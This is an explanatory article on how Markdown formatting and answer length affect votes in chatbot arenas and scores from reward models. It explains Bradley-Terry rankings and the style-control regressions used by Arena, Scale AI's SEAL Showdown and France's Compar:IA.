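# Markdown and Formatting Preferences in Human-Vote Arenas and Reward Models

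## Markdown, pairwise votes and learned judges

Chatbots commonly write their answers in Markdown, which uses plain-text marks that a chat interface displays as headings, bullet points, bold words and other formatting. Formatted answers tend to win more often on public websites where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one. They also tend to get higher scores from the automatic judges that companies use to train and test chatbots. The votes produce widely cited rankings of AI models, and the scores help shape how later models write, so it matters whether formatting wins because it helps people read or merely because it makes an answer look well done.

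### What Markdown does to an answer

Suppose somebody asks how to check the free disk space on a Linux computer. A model might produce this text:

````
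## Checking free disk space 💾

Type this in a terminal and press Enter:

```
df -h
```

Then read these columns:

- **Size**: total capacity
- **Used**: space taken
- **Avail**: space left
````

The chat interface converts the marks, and the person who asked sees this:

> #### Checking free disk space 💾
>
> Type this in a terminal and press Enter:
>
> ```
> df -h
> ```
>
> Then read these columns:
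>
> - **Size**: total capacity
> - **Used**: space taken
> - **Avail**: space left

A model could also have put the same answer in plain prose:

> Running df -h in a terminal shows free disk space. In the output, Size is the total capacity, Used is the space taken and Avail is the space left.

The hash signs make a header, which labels a section so that readers of a long answer can jump to the right part. A hyphen at the start of a line makes a list item. Lists separate parallel points so that readers can take them one at a time, and numbered lists do the same for steps in order. Double asterisks make text bold, which highlights the words a reader should find first. The backticks above and below the command make a code block, which keeps every space and symbol as typed so that readers can copy the command safely. The emoji is an ordinary character that needs no conversion, but it is included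 here because models often put emoji in headers and list items, as decoration or to mark the start of a topic.

The formatted answer and the prose answer form a same-content pair, meaning they differ only in formatting. In real comparisons between chatbots, the two answers rarely have the same content.

### How an arena collects votes

An arena is a public site that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous models' answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one. A user types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The user can vote for one, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison, together with its vote, is called a battle. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but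 Arena's *FAQ* excludes those votes from the ranking.

Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because it is easier to ask thousands of strangers which of two answers is better than to hold them all to one grading scheme. But the site doesn't collect the reasons for their choices, so a vote for the bulleted disk-space answer looks the same in the data whether the voter liked the bullets or noticed that the other answer's command was wrong.

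The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at UC Berkeley under LMSYS, a research collective. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a separate website for the project, which became known as LMArena. In January 2026 it dropped the "LM" and became Arena, since by then it compared much more than language models.

Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes on the platform from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) showed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, from June 2026, chief executive Angelopoulos claimed more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors for the whole platform, which also covers images, video and coding.

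### From votes to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Most pairs of models meet only now and then, and a win over a strong opponent should count for more than a win over a weak one. Arena handles both problems with the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per model. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(\beta_A - \beta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}.$$

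The difference $\beta_A - \beta_B$ is the log-odds of a win for A. If A wins three battles in four, its odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If A and B are equally strong, the difference is zero and A's probability of winning is one half.

Arena estimates the strengths with a logistic regression. Each battle supplies an outcome and a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength matter, so one model's strength can be fixed at zero. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the update in which the site switched to this method from the Elo system used in chess. Elo ratings change after every game and give recent games more weight, which suits chess players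 because they can improve. A released model mostly stays the same, so LMSYS saw no reason for the order of battles to affect the ratings.

Arena publishes the strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings. One unit of log-odds becomes $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7 points, and a constant such as 1,000 shifts the whole scale upwards:

$$\text{score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta.$$

(Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it cosmetic. For strengths in natural log-odds the division by $\ln 10$ is needed as well, as Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* spells out.)

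On the December 2023 leaderboard, which made no adjustment for style, GPT-4-Turbo had 1217 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had 1112. Dividing the 105-point gap by 173.7 gives 0.604 units of log-odds, and sigmoid(0.604) is about 0.65. The scores therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 65 battles in 100, counting each tie as half a win. A 10-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51.4%, and a 200-point gap to 76%.

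This regression includes no information about the content or style of the answers. If voters like bullet points and a model uses many of them, the extra wins raise its estimated strength just as wins for correct answers do. Style control, an extension that adds differences in length and formatting to the regression, is meant to separate these two effects.

Even a small effect can matter here because the leading models have similar scores. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, 7 points separated first place from second, and 34 points separated first from fifteenth. By the formula above, the leader would beat the second model about 51% of the time and the fifteenth about 55%. Where scores already include style control, these are predictions for answers of equal style. Because the margins are so small, Arena prints a range of possible ranks beside each score. A model's best possible rank is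 one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. A study by researchers at MIT and IBM, covered in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to put a different model in first place.

### Reward models and AI judges

Human votes are slow to collect, and training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people could supply one at a time. Developers therefore use substitutes built from preference data, which consists of prompts, pairs of answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Arena battles are one example. Chiang and colleagues list another, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations judged by 143 people. The arena data of January 2024 came from 90,051 people, so datasets of similar size can reflect the preferences of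 very different numbers of people.

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score answers, whose score then serves as the training signal for another model. Its usual training recipe is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to single answers rather than to whole chatbots. The reward model gives the preferred answer a score $r_1$ and the rejected answer a score $r_2$, and training adjusts it to reduce

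$$-\ln \text{sigmoid}(r_1 - r_2).$$

The reward model's training loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected answer scores higher. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no person has seen.

The chatbot then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Repeating this process many times is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on preferred and rejected answers, but the preference data still determine which kinds of answer become more likely.

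If the preferred answers in the data contain more bullet points than the rejected ones, the reward model can lower its training loss by giving bullet points some credit. The loss depends only on which answer won, so it does not distinguish bullets that helped a reader from bullets that happened to be in the better answer. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores then rewards it for using more bullets.

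An AI judge is a general language model that a developer or researcher prompts to say which of two answers is better, or to grade one. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that Chiang and colleagues mention, use GPT-4 this way as a substitute for human judgement. AI judges can also label pairs for a preference dataset, and any reward model trained on that dataset then learns their preferences. Reward models and AI judges are the "learned judges" in this section's title. They normally receive an answer as raw text, with the hash signs and asterisks still in it, while arena voters see the formatted page.

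Arena's votes can influence new models in more than one way. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its users' feedback with model developers to help them build better models. Developers also enter unreleased models in battles under codenames and can use the results to choose what to release. A developer who tests several variants and keeps the one voters like most lets voters' preferences shape the product, including its formatting, without training on the votes. LMArena has welcomed this kind of optimisation, though whether it is good depends on what voters prefer.

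### Winning, causing and deserving

People who discuss formatting and votes often run together claims that need different evidence.

Anyone with the votes and the text of the answers can check by counting whether formatted answers win more often. They could win more often even if no voter cared about formatting, for instance if the strongest models also used the most headers.

Formatting causes a win only if changing the layout alone would change the result. Statistical controls help, but only with differences the analyst thought to measure. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which introduced style control, calls its own analysis observational and names randomised trials as a next step. Pairs of responses with the same content but different formatting give more direct evidence, provided the rewriting doesn't change the content.

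Vote counts alone can't establish that a formatted answer's win is undeserved, because that judgment depends on what makes an answer good. Someone who picks the formatted disk-space answer because the command stands out and is easy to copy has received a better answer. The same choice would be a mistake if the command were wrong and the tidy columns made it look reliable.

Arena also corrects for position bias. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles, and found that the votes from these battles favoured the answer on the left. It added a term to the Bradley-Terry regression to absorb the effect. Unlike position, formatting such as a header or a list can make an answer better, which is why the correction for formatting is disputed and the correction for position is not.

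A format preference is a measured tendency to favour formatted answers, whether or not it is justified. Format bias is the part of that preference that does not reflect any benefit to the reader. A voter or learned judge can have a strong format preference but little format bias if the formatting mostly helps. To measure the bias, researchers need evidence about the benefit, such as whether readers find facts faster or make fewer errors.

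### Why length has to come in

Longer answers tend to have more formatting. They have more room for headers and lists, and a model covering eight points will often write eight bullets. Voters also favour longer answers, so an analysis that counts only the bullets will attribute some of the effect of length to them.

In the LMSYS analysis of votes on models from 2024, most of the apparent advantage of lists was associated with longer answers. LMSYS estimated style coefficients, each of which gives the change in log-odds of winning for one standard deviation of difference in a style feature. With only Markdown features in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, or about 19 points on the Elo-style scale. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, or about 5 points. The coefficient for length fell only slightly when Markdown features were added, from 0.267 to 0.249.

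Lists may still matter, because if writing in lists leads a model to say more, part of their effect is counted as an effect of length. Length is also mixed up with substance. LMSYS gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that explains its steps, which makes it longer and quite possibly better. Even pairs with the same content can differ in length, because Markdown marks add characters and people who turn prose into bullets tend to drop connecting words. A fair test of formatting therefore has to report the length of each version.

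## How style control separates formatting from model strength

Formatting, length and model strength can all raise a model's win rate at once, so an analyst controlling for style has to estimate their effects together. Sports statisticians treat home advantage similarly, adding a term for the venue to the Bradley-Terry model because a home team wins more often than its strength alone would predict. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a software package for these models, calls such terms "contest-specific effects" because they describe the match rather than either player.

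Style control treats a longer or more heavily formatted answer as having an advantage separate from the model's strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in an August 2024 LMSYS post, *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

### From a battle to a row of numbers

Li and colleagues kept the ordinary regression's column for each model and added four columns. These record the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. They measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

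Two invented battles illustrate the regression's input. In the first, model A writes 600 tokens with 3 headers, 8 list items and 5 bold passages, and beats model B, which writes 400 tokens with 1 header, no list items and 5 bold passages. In the second, model C writes 300 tokens with no headers, 4 list items and 1 bold passage. Model A, now on the right, writes 500 tokens with 2 headers, 4 list items and 3 bold passages, and wins again.

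| Battle | A | B | C | Length | Headers | Lists | Bold | Left model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| C against A | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Each style entry is a relative difference. If the left answer has $a$ tokens (or headers, or list items) and the right answer has $b$, the entry is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

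LMSYS divides the difference between two answers' token counts by their sum, so 600 tokens against 400 gives 200/1,000, or 0.2. It divided by the sum because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in an answer of 500 but double an answer of 20. The formula gives about 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500 and 0.33 for 40 against 20. AlpacaEval's length-controlled version instead divides the difference by its standard deviation and then compresses large values with a tanh function. Under that formula, a 20-token gap counts the same whether the answers are short or long.

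The relative difference works better for length than for Markdown. If only one answer has headers, the entry is 1 or −1 no matter how many headers it has. The formatted disk-space answer has only one header and three bullets, but against plain prose it gets the maximum value for headers, lists and bold, the same as an answer with ten times as much of each.

If neither answer has any headers, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, and the post includes no rule for that case. Zero is the natural choice, since the answers don't differ. A programmer can set it directly or add 1 to every denominator, but adding 1 also changes the values for other battles. One header against none would then count as 0.5 instead of 1, and twelve against none as 0.92.

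### Fitting strength and style together

The next step puts the four features on a common scale by measuring each in standard deviations across all battles. Write $X_i$ for the model columns of battle $i$ and $Z_i$ for its standardised style columns. Style control then assumes

$$P(\text{left model wins battle } i) = \text{sigmoid}(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma),$$

where $\beta$ holds the model strengths and $\gamma$ the style coefficients. With A on the left and B on the right, the expression in brackets is $\beta_A - \beta_B$ plus each style difference multiplied by its coefficient. If $p_i$ is this predicted probability and $Y_i$ is 1 for a win by the left model and 0 otherwise, the regression picks the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that minimise

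$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,Y_i \ln p_i + (1-Y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

over the $n$ battles. (Li and colleagues also weighted the battles, because some models appear far more often than others.) It matters that the fit is joint. If an analyst estimated the strengths first and looked for style effects in what was left over, the strengths would already include much of the advantage from style.

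In the earlier example of a 600-token answer against a 400-token one, the relative length difference is 0.2. If we assume this feature has a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference is 0.5 standard deviations. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so the longer answer gains 0.5 × 0.249, or about 0.125 in log-odds. That is about 22 points on the Elo-style scale, enough to raise the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 53%.

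If A always had this 200-token advantage over B and won 53% of their battles, the ordinary regression would put A about 22 points ahead. Style control with the same length coefficient would give the two models equal scores. The size of the length effect depends on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 0.2, the 200-token gap would be worth 43 points, or a 56% chance of winning.

### The 2024 coefficients

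LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with Markdown alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the regression with only Markdown features, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in lists, headers and bold at once gains 0.211 in log-odds, or about 37 points. When the regression also includes length, the same lead adds 0.074, or about 13 points. The coefficient falls by 72% for lists, 66% for bold and 45% for headers.

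The coefficients shrink because answers with more Markdown also tend to be longer. In a linear regression, an exact formula connects the two versions of a coefficient, and it should hold roughly in this logistic one:

$$\gamma_{\text{lists, without length}} \approx \gamma_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_{\text{length}} \times d.$$

Here $d$ is how many standard deviations the length difference rises when the list difference rises by one standard deviation, with the models, headers and bold held equal. The estimates give 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249$d$, so $d$ is about 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.15 for bold and 0.08 for headers. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the list coefficient shrank the most because extra list items came with more extra length than extra headers did.

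The length coefficient changes far less, because the Markdown effects it picks up when the regression leaves out Markdown are small to begin with.

### Which battles determine a style coefficient

Because every model has its own strength term, a style coefficient can't be estimated just from list-heavy models winning more often. If model A always wrote ten bullets and model B always wrote two, A would have eight more bullets in every battle between them, and strength or bullets could explain A's wins equally well.

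Estimating the coefficient requires a model's formatting to vary from answer to answer. Suppose A wins 60% of the battles in which it has many more bullets than B (log-odds 0.41), and 55% of those in which it has only a few more (log-odds 0.20). The models' fixed strengths can't explain this difference, because the same two models met in both groups of battles. If the groups are one standard deviation apart on the list feature and otherwise alike, the list coefficient is the difference in log-odds, about 0.2.

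(There is a small exception. Relative differences don't add up exactly across models: if three models always wrote 600, 400 and 200 tokens, the gaps between neighbours would be 0.20 and 0.33, but the gap between the first and the last would be 0.50, not 0.53. The regression could use that discrepancy to separate length from strength even if no model ever varied its length. An estimate that rested on it would deserve little trust.)

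Both models answer the same prompt, so if a user asks for a list and both write one, most of the effect of the request cancels out. But when a model writes more bullets than usual, its answer may also contain more substance, so the style coefficient can include some of the effect of that substance.

Style control then uses these coefficients to adjust each model's score, roughly by subtracting the estimated effect of its average style difference from its opponents. This assumes that a consistent style difference between two models affects voters in the same way as style variation among a single model's answers. The regression provides almost no check on that assumption, because the model-strength terms can absorb nearly any effect of a model's usual style.

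### Why features that occur together share the credit

Many chatbot answers start every bullet with a bold label. If list items and bold text always increased and decreased together, a coefficient of 0.05 for lists and 0 for bold would predict the same votes as 0 for lists and 0.05 for bold. The data would determine only the sum of the two coefficients. In practice, some answers have bold text without lists or lists without bold text, and the separate estimates depend heavily on those answers.

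Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured this overlap on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Using 137,113 French-language battles among 116 models, they fitted each formatting feature alone and then together with the other four. Both fits included a strength term for every model. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

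| Feature | Fitted alone | Fitted with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

When a feature is fitted alone, its estimated effect includes the effects of other features that usually appear with it. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading either column as a feature's own contribution. The problem is less serious for a leaderboard, which adjusts a model's score using the total contribution of all the features, than for a developer who wants to know whether adding bold text to an answer would win votes.

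Style control also assumes that the effects of different formatting features add up. But bold text, for example, might matter more in an answer that already has headers. Zilinskas and colleagues tested for such combinations by including the products of all ten pairs of formatting features. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the five original estimates moved by at most one percentage point. Adding the effects is therefore a reasonable simplification, at least on Compar:IA.

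### Versions on other arenas

In April 2025, Arena published an extension called sentiment control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression because they suspected that style went beyond layout. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, built its own arena inside a chat application, where it occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. The arena's technical report, *SEAL Showdown* (2025), describes a style control that includes the time each answer takes to load.

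| Version | Formatting features | Other style features | How it measures differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | Headers, list items, bold | Length | Relative difference, standardised |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Headers, lists, bold, emoji | Length, five classes of tone | The 2024 method, extended |
| Scale AI, 2025 | One count of all Markdown elements | Length, loading time | Difference in counts or time |
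| Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026 | Headers, list items, bold, code blocks, emoji | In a second regression: length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure | Plain difference, standardised |

For sentiment control, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each chatbot's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter. With all the style and sentiment variables in the regression, Chen and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold, all close to the 2024 values. The coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative.

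Tone overlaps with the other features too. When Chen and colleagues dropped length and Markdown from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.004), but the regression holds the tone label constant. If emoji help by making an answer look cheerful, the tone coefficients may include that effect.

Scale AI counts Markdown elements in an answer's parse tree, the structure a program builds when it identifies headers, lists and bold text. Zilinskas and colleagues instead search the raw text for patterns, such as a line starting with one to six hash signs and a space. A comment in a block of Python code can match that pattern, so it counts as a header unless the analyst removes code first, whereas a parser would recognise it as code. But Scale AI's single total can't show whether headers and lists have different effects.

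Scale AI's regression has two further terms, a fixed intercept and a marker for the model the user was already talking to. The report doesn't give the style coefficients, but it says that longer answers, richer formatting and longer loading times were all associated with more wins. Scale AI guesses that users assume a slower answer is more thorough.

Coefficients from different arenas are hard to compare when they measure formatting differently. The estimate for bold on Compar:IA, 19.0% higher odds, equals 0.174 in log-odds, while the Markdown-only estimate for bold from LMSYS was 0.056. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the first figure is for a standard deviation of the plain difference and the second is for a standard deviation of the relative difference. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that French users like bold text three times as much. Twelve bold passages against none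 is a much larger plain difference than one against none, but the relative difference is the same in both cases.

Two arenas with identical formulas would still have different standard deviations if their models' styles varied by different amounts. The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression, which is why the list coefficient changed when length was added. They depend on how ties are counted too: Compar:IA's analysts dropped them, while Scale AI counted them as half a win. A fairer comparison would use both the coefficients and the standard deviations to calculate how far each regression moves the predicted chance of winning for the same pair of answers.

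### How style control became the default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard. An undated copy of the text leaderboard on Hugging Face, with a Grok 3 preview from February 2025 at the top, lists the raw rank first and the style-controlled rank second. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its leaderboard for models with web search would default to the Bradley-Terry model without style control, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. This exception suggests that style control was already the default for ordinary chat, so the switch probably came between February and August 2025.

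The independent tracker LLM Reference labels the style-controlled text leaderboard of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, but it publishes only one version of its image, video and web-development leaderboards.

Style control seems to have remained based on length and Markdown. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, released token and Markdown counts for use in style control and found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. Its description of those counts doesn't mention emoji or tone, although Chen and colleagues had planned to bring sentiment control to every leaderboard category. LMArena later released Arena-Rank, the open-source package that computes its leaderboards, with an example that reproduces the style-controlled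 ranking.

The regression also includes terms unrelated to style. In May 2026, when Arena started counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats, it added the correction for position and another for the model's company. A model had an advantage in those battles if the same company's models had written the earlier answers in the conversation, perhaps because its answer then fitted better with what the user had already read.

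## How far rankings move when style is controlled

When LMSYS first applied style control in August 2024, one model fell 12 places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. Style effects that barely change the odds in a single battle can cause shifts this large.

### From a coefficient to a change in rank

Style control changes a model's score by roughly the style coefficient times the model's average style gap from its opponents. Even a small coefficient, such as 0.03, can change rankings, because a model that always formats heavily gets the advantage in nearly every battle and neighbouring models on a leaderboard often have almost the same score.

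If a model's answers exceed its opponents' by half a standard deviation, on average, in length, lists, headers and bold, style adds about 0.16 to its log-odds of winning (half of 0.323, the sum of the four coefficients from 2024). That raises its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 54%, or 28 points on the Elo-style scale. The leader on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 had 1,527 points. If it lost 28 points and its rivals lost none, it would drop to tenth place.

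Controlling for style also changes the scores of a model's rivals, so its change in rank depends on how its style compares with that of the models ranked near it. A long-winded model keeps its place if those models are equally long-winded, and a model of average style can climb if the models just above it lose points.

Changes in rank are not always proportional to changes in score, because models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank. A change of a few points can break a tie and move a model several places, while a larger change may leave its rank the same.

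### Chatbot Arena in 2024

LMSYS compared the raw ranking with three others, adjusted for length, for Markdown, and for both. The table shows 10 of the 20 models compared. The last column comes from a separate ranking for harder prompts.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, raw → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 4 |
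| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 → 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 11 → 7 |

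Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking. Controlling for both length and Markdown spread them from fourth to 18th. The two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini, fell the furthest, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's everyday experience suggested otherwise. The adjusted ranking fits that experience better, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because the people who expected Claude to do better could have been wrong.

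Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the regression controlled for length alone, eight when it controlled for Markdown alone, and six when it controlled for both. This suggests that its answers stood out more for being plainly formatted than for being short. The eight-place gain overstates the effect of formatting because that regression left out length.

Gemini 1.5 Pro rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, fell three with the Markdown control alone, and kept its original rank with both. Its answers were probably short for the amount of formatting they contained, so the two corrections cancelled out.

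Most of these patterns reappeared on hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to share first place with ChatGPT-4o and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3 Opus rose seven places. GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to seventh under either control alone and to 11th under both, so length and Markdown each seem to have contributed to its high raw rank. The falls of the small models therefore don't depend on easy or casual questions. (Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge takes the place of the voters, has a style-controlled version too. The regression needs only a winner for each pair of answers, and it makes no difference to the method whether a person or a model picked the winner.)

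A later copy of the text leaderboard on Hugging Face shows smaller changes at the top. A preview of xAI's Grok 3 shared first place in the raw ranking, with 1,404 points from 9,871 votes, and came third with style control. When Arena added emoji and tone to the regression in 2025, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote in a more neutral tone, rose noticeably. The regression still controlled for length and Markdown, so emoji and tone may not account for all of these shifts.

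### SEAL Showdown and the case of o3

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena in which users of a chat application compare their current model's answer with an opponent's, with both models' names hidden. Users can decline a comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't skip one because they dislike what the models wrote. After a comparison, the conversation continues from the winning answer.

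Each participant must verify their identity and may have only one account. About 60% took part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles supplied 95.3% of the total, so a small group of enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking. The participants are still unusual, since 88.6% have been to college and their median age is 31. Most of their prompts are conversational, and only 12.4% are about coding.

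Scale AI controlled for loading time, length and Markdown, separately and then together. The table gives the ranks of all 13 models in September 2025. "Thinking" marks versions of Claude that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Raw rank | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
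| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
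| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Controlling for length changed the top of the ranking more than controlling for Markdown did. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and the length control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Markdown control left Pro in first place and moved Flash up two places. No model moved more than three places under the combined control, but with only 13 models and many shared ranks, there were few places to move.

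Loading time mattered most for models that think before they answer. Controlling for it alone lowered Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) from second to seventh. A weakness of this correction is that extra thinking takes time but can also improve the answer. Scale AI found that the thinking versions did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

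Markdown had its largest effect on two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Scale AI collected answers through the model companies' APIs and noticed that these two did not consistently use Markdown there. It used the raw output rather than adding an instruction to format answers where appropriate, so voters would often have seen a plain answer from o3 beside a formatted one from its opponent.

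Controlling for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. Controlling for length alone lowered it to 10th, and controlling for loading time alone lowered it to 11th. With all three controls it stayed ninth, because the length and loading-time corrections offset the gain from the Markdown correction. Comparing only the raw and fully adjusted ranks would therefore miss the effects of style on o3.

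The Markdown control also raised o4-mini's score significantly but left it in 12th place. On the fully adjusted leaderboard, it shared that rank with Llama 4 Maverick and was 32 points below o3, so it needed many more points to move up.

The regression raised o3's score to account for its missing formatting, using the average effect of formatting across all models and prompts. It therefore can't show how voters would have judged o3's answers in Markdown, and Scale AI says the problem needs further analysis. A single instruction to use Markdown might have raised o3's raw rank without making the model more capable.

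### Compar:IA and its 116 models

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas, who works for the platform, wrote the September 2026 study of its votes with two co-authors from Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. This is a possible conflict of interest, since Compar:IA shows the style-controlled ranking by default. But the paper doesn't defend that default, and recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

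Zilinskas and colleagues started from a public release with roughly 208,000 user reactions and kept 137,293 French-language battles with a clear winner. The platform had picked the two models at random in 72% of these battles, and users had chosen the pair in 19%. Most of the rest were deliberate pairings of a large model with a small one. Many users keep chatting after they vote, so the researchers reconstructed the text on the screen at the time of the vote. Otherwise, 11.2% of the conversations would have included answers the voter had not yet seen.

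In the table, formatting control means their regression with formatting features alone, and full control adds length and language. Full control used only the 127,092 battles that had language measurements. Both regressions covered the same 116 models.

| Model | Rank, raw → formatting control | Change in rank under full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2512) | 3 → 24 | 33 places down |
| Mistral Small (2603) | 9 → 33 | 35 places down |
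| gpt-oss-120b | 37 → 56 | 48 places down |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 → 27 | 43 places up |
| o4-mini | 76 → 63 | 28 places up |

One model fell 21 places even though the scores before and after formatting control had a correlation of 0.985. A correlation across 116 models mostly reflects the wide gap between the best and the worst, which style control hardly changes, while a model's rank depends on much smaller gaps between neighbours. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.985 would still allow typical shifts of about 17% of a standard deviation, or about eight places near the middle of the ranking.

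Models with unusual formatting moved further. The correlation between a model's average formatting and the change in its score was −0.98, about what we would expect if the change is a coefficient multiplied by a style gap. This correlation confirms that the regression works as designed, but not that models that format heavily deserved to fall. The French company Mistral made three of the most affected models, the two in the table and Mistral Medium (2508), which fell from second to 15th.

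For most pairs of models, controlling for formatting did not change which one scored higher. Zilinskas and colleagues found that 7,273 battles, or 5.3% of the total, were between models whose order had changed. The top of a leaderboard can therefore change a lot even when the predicted winner of most battles stays the same.

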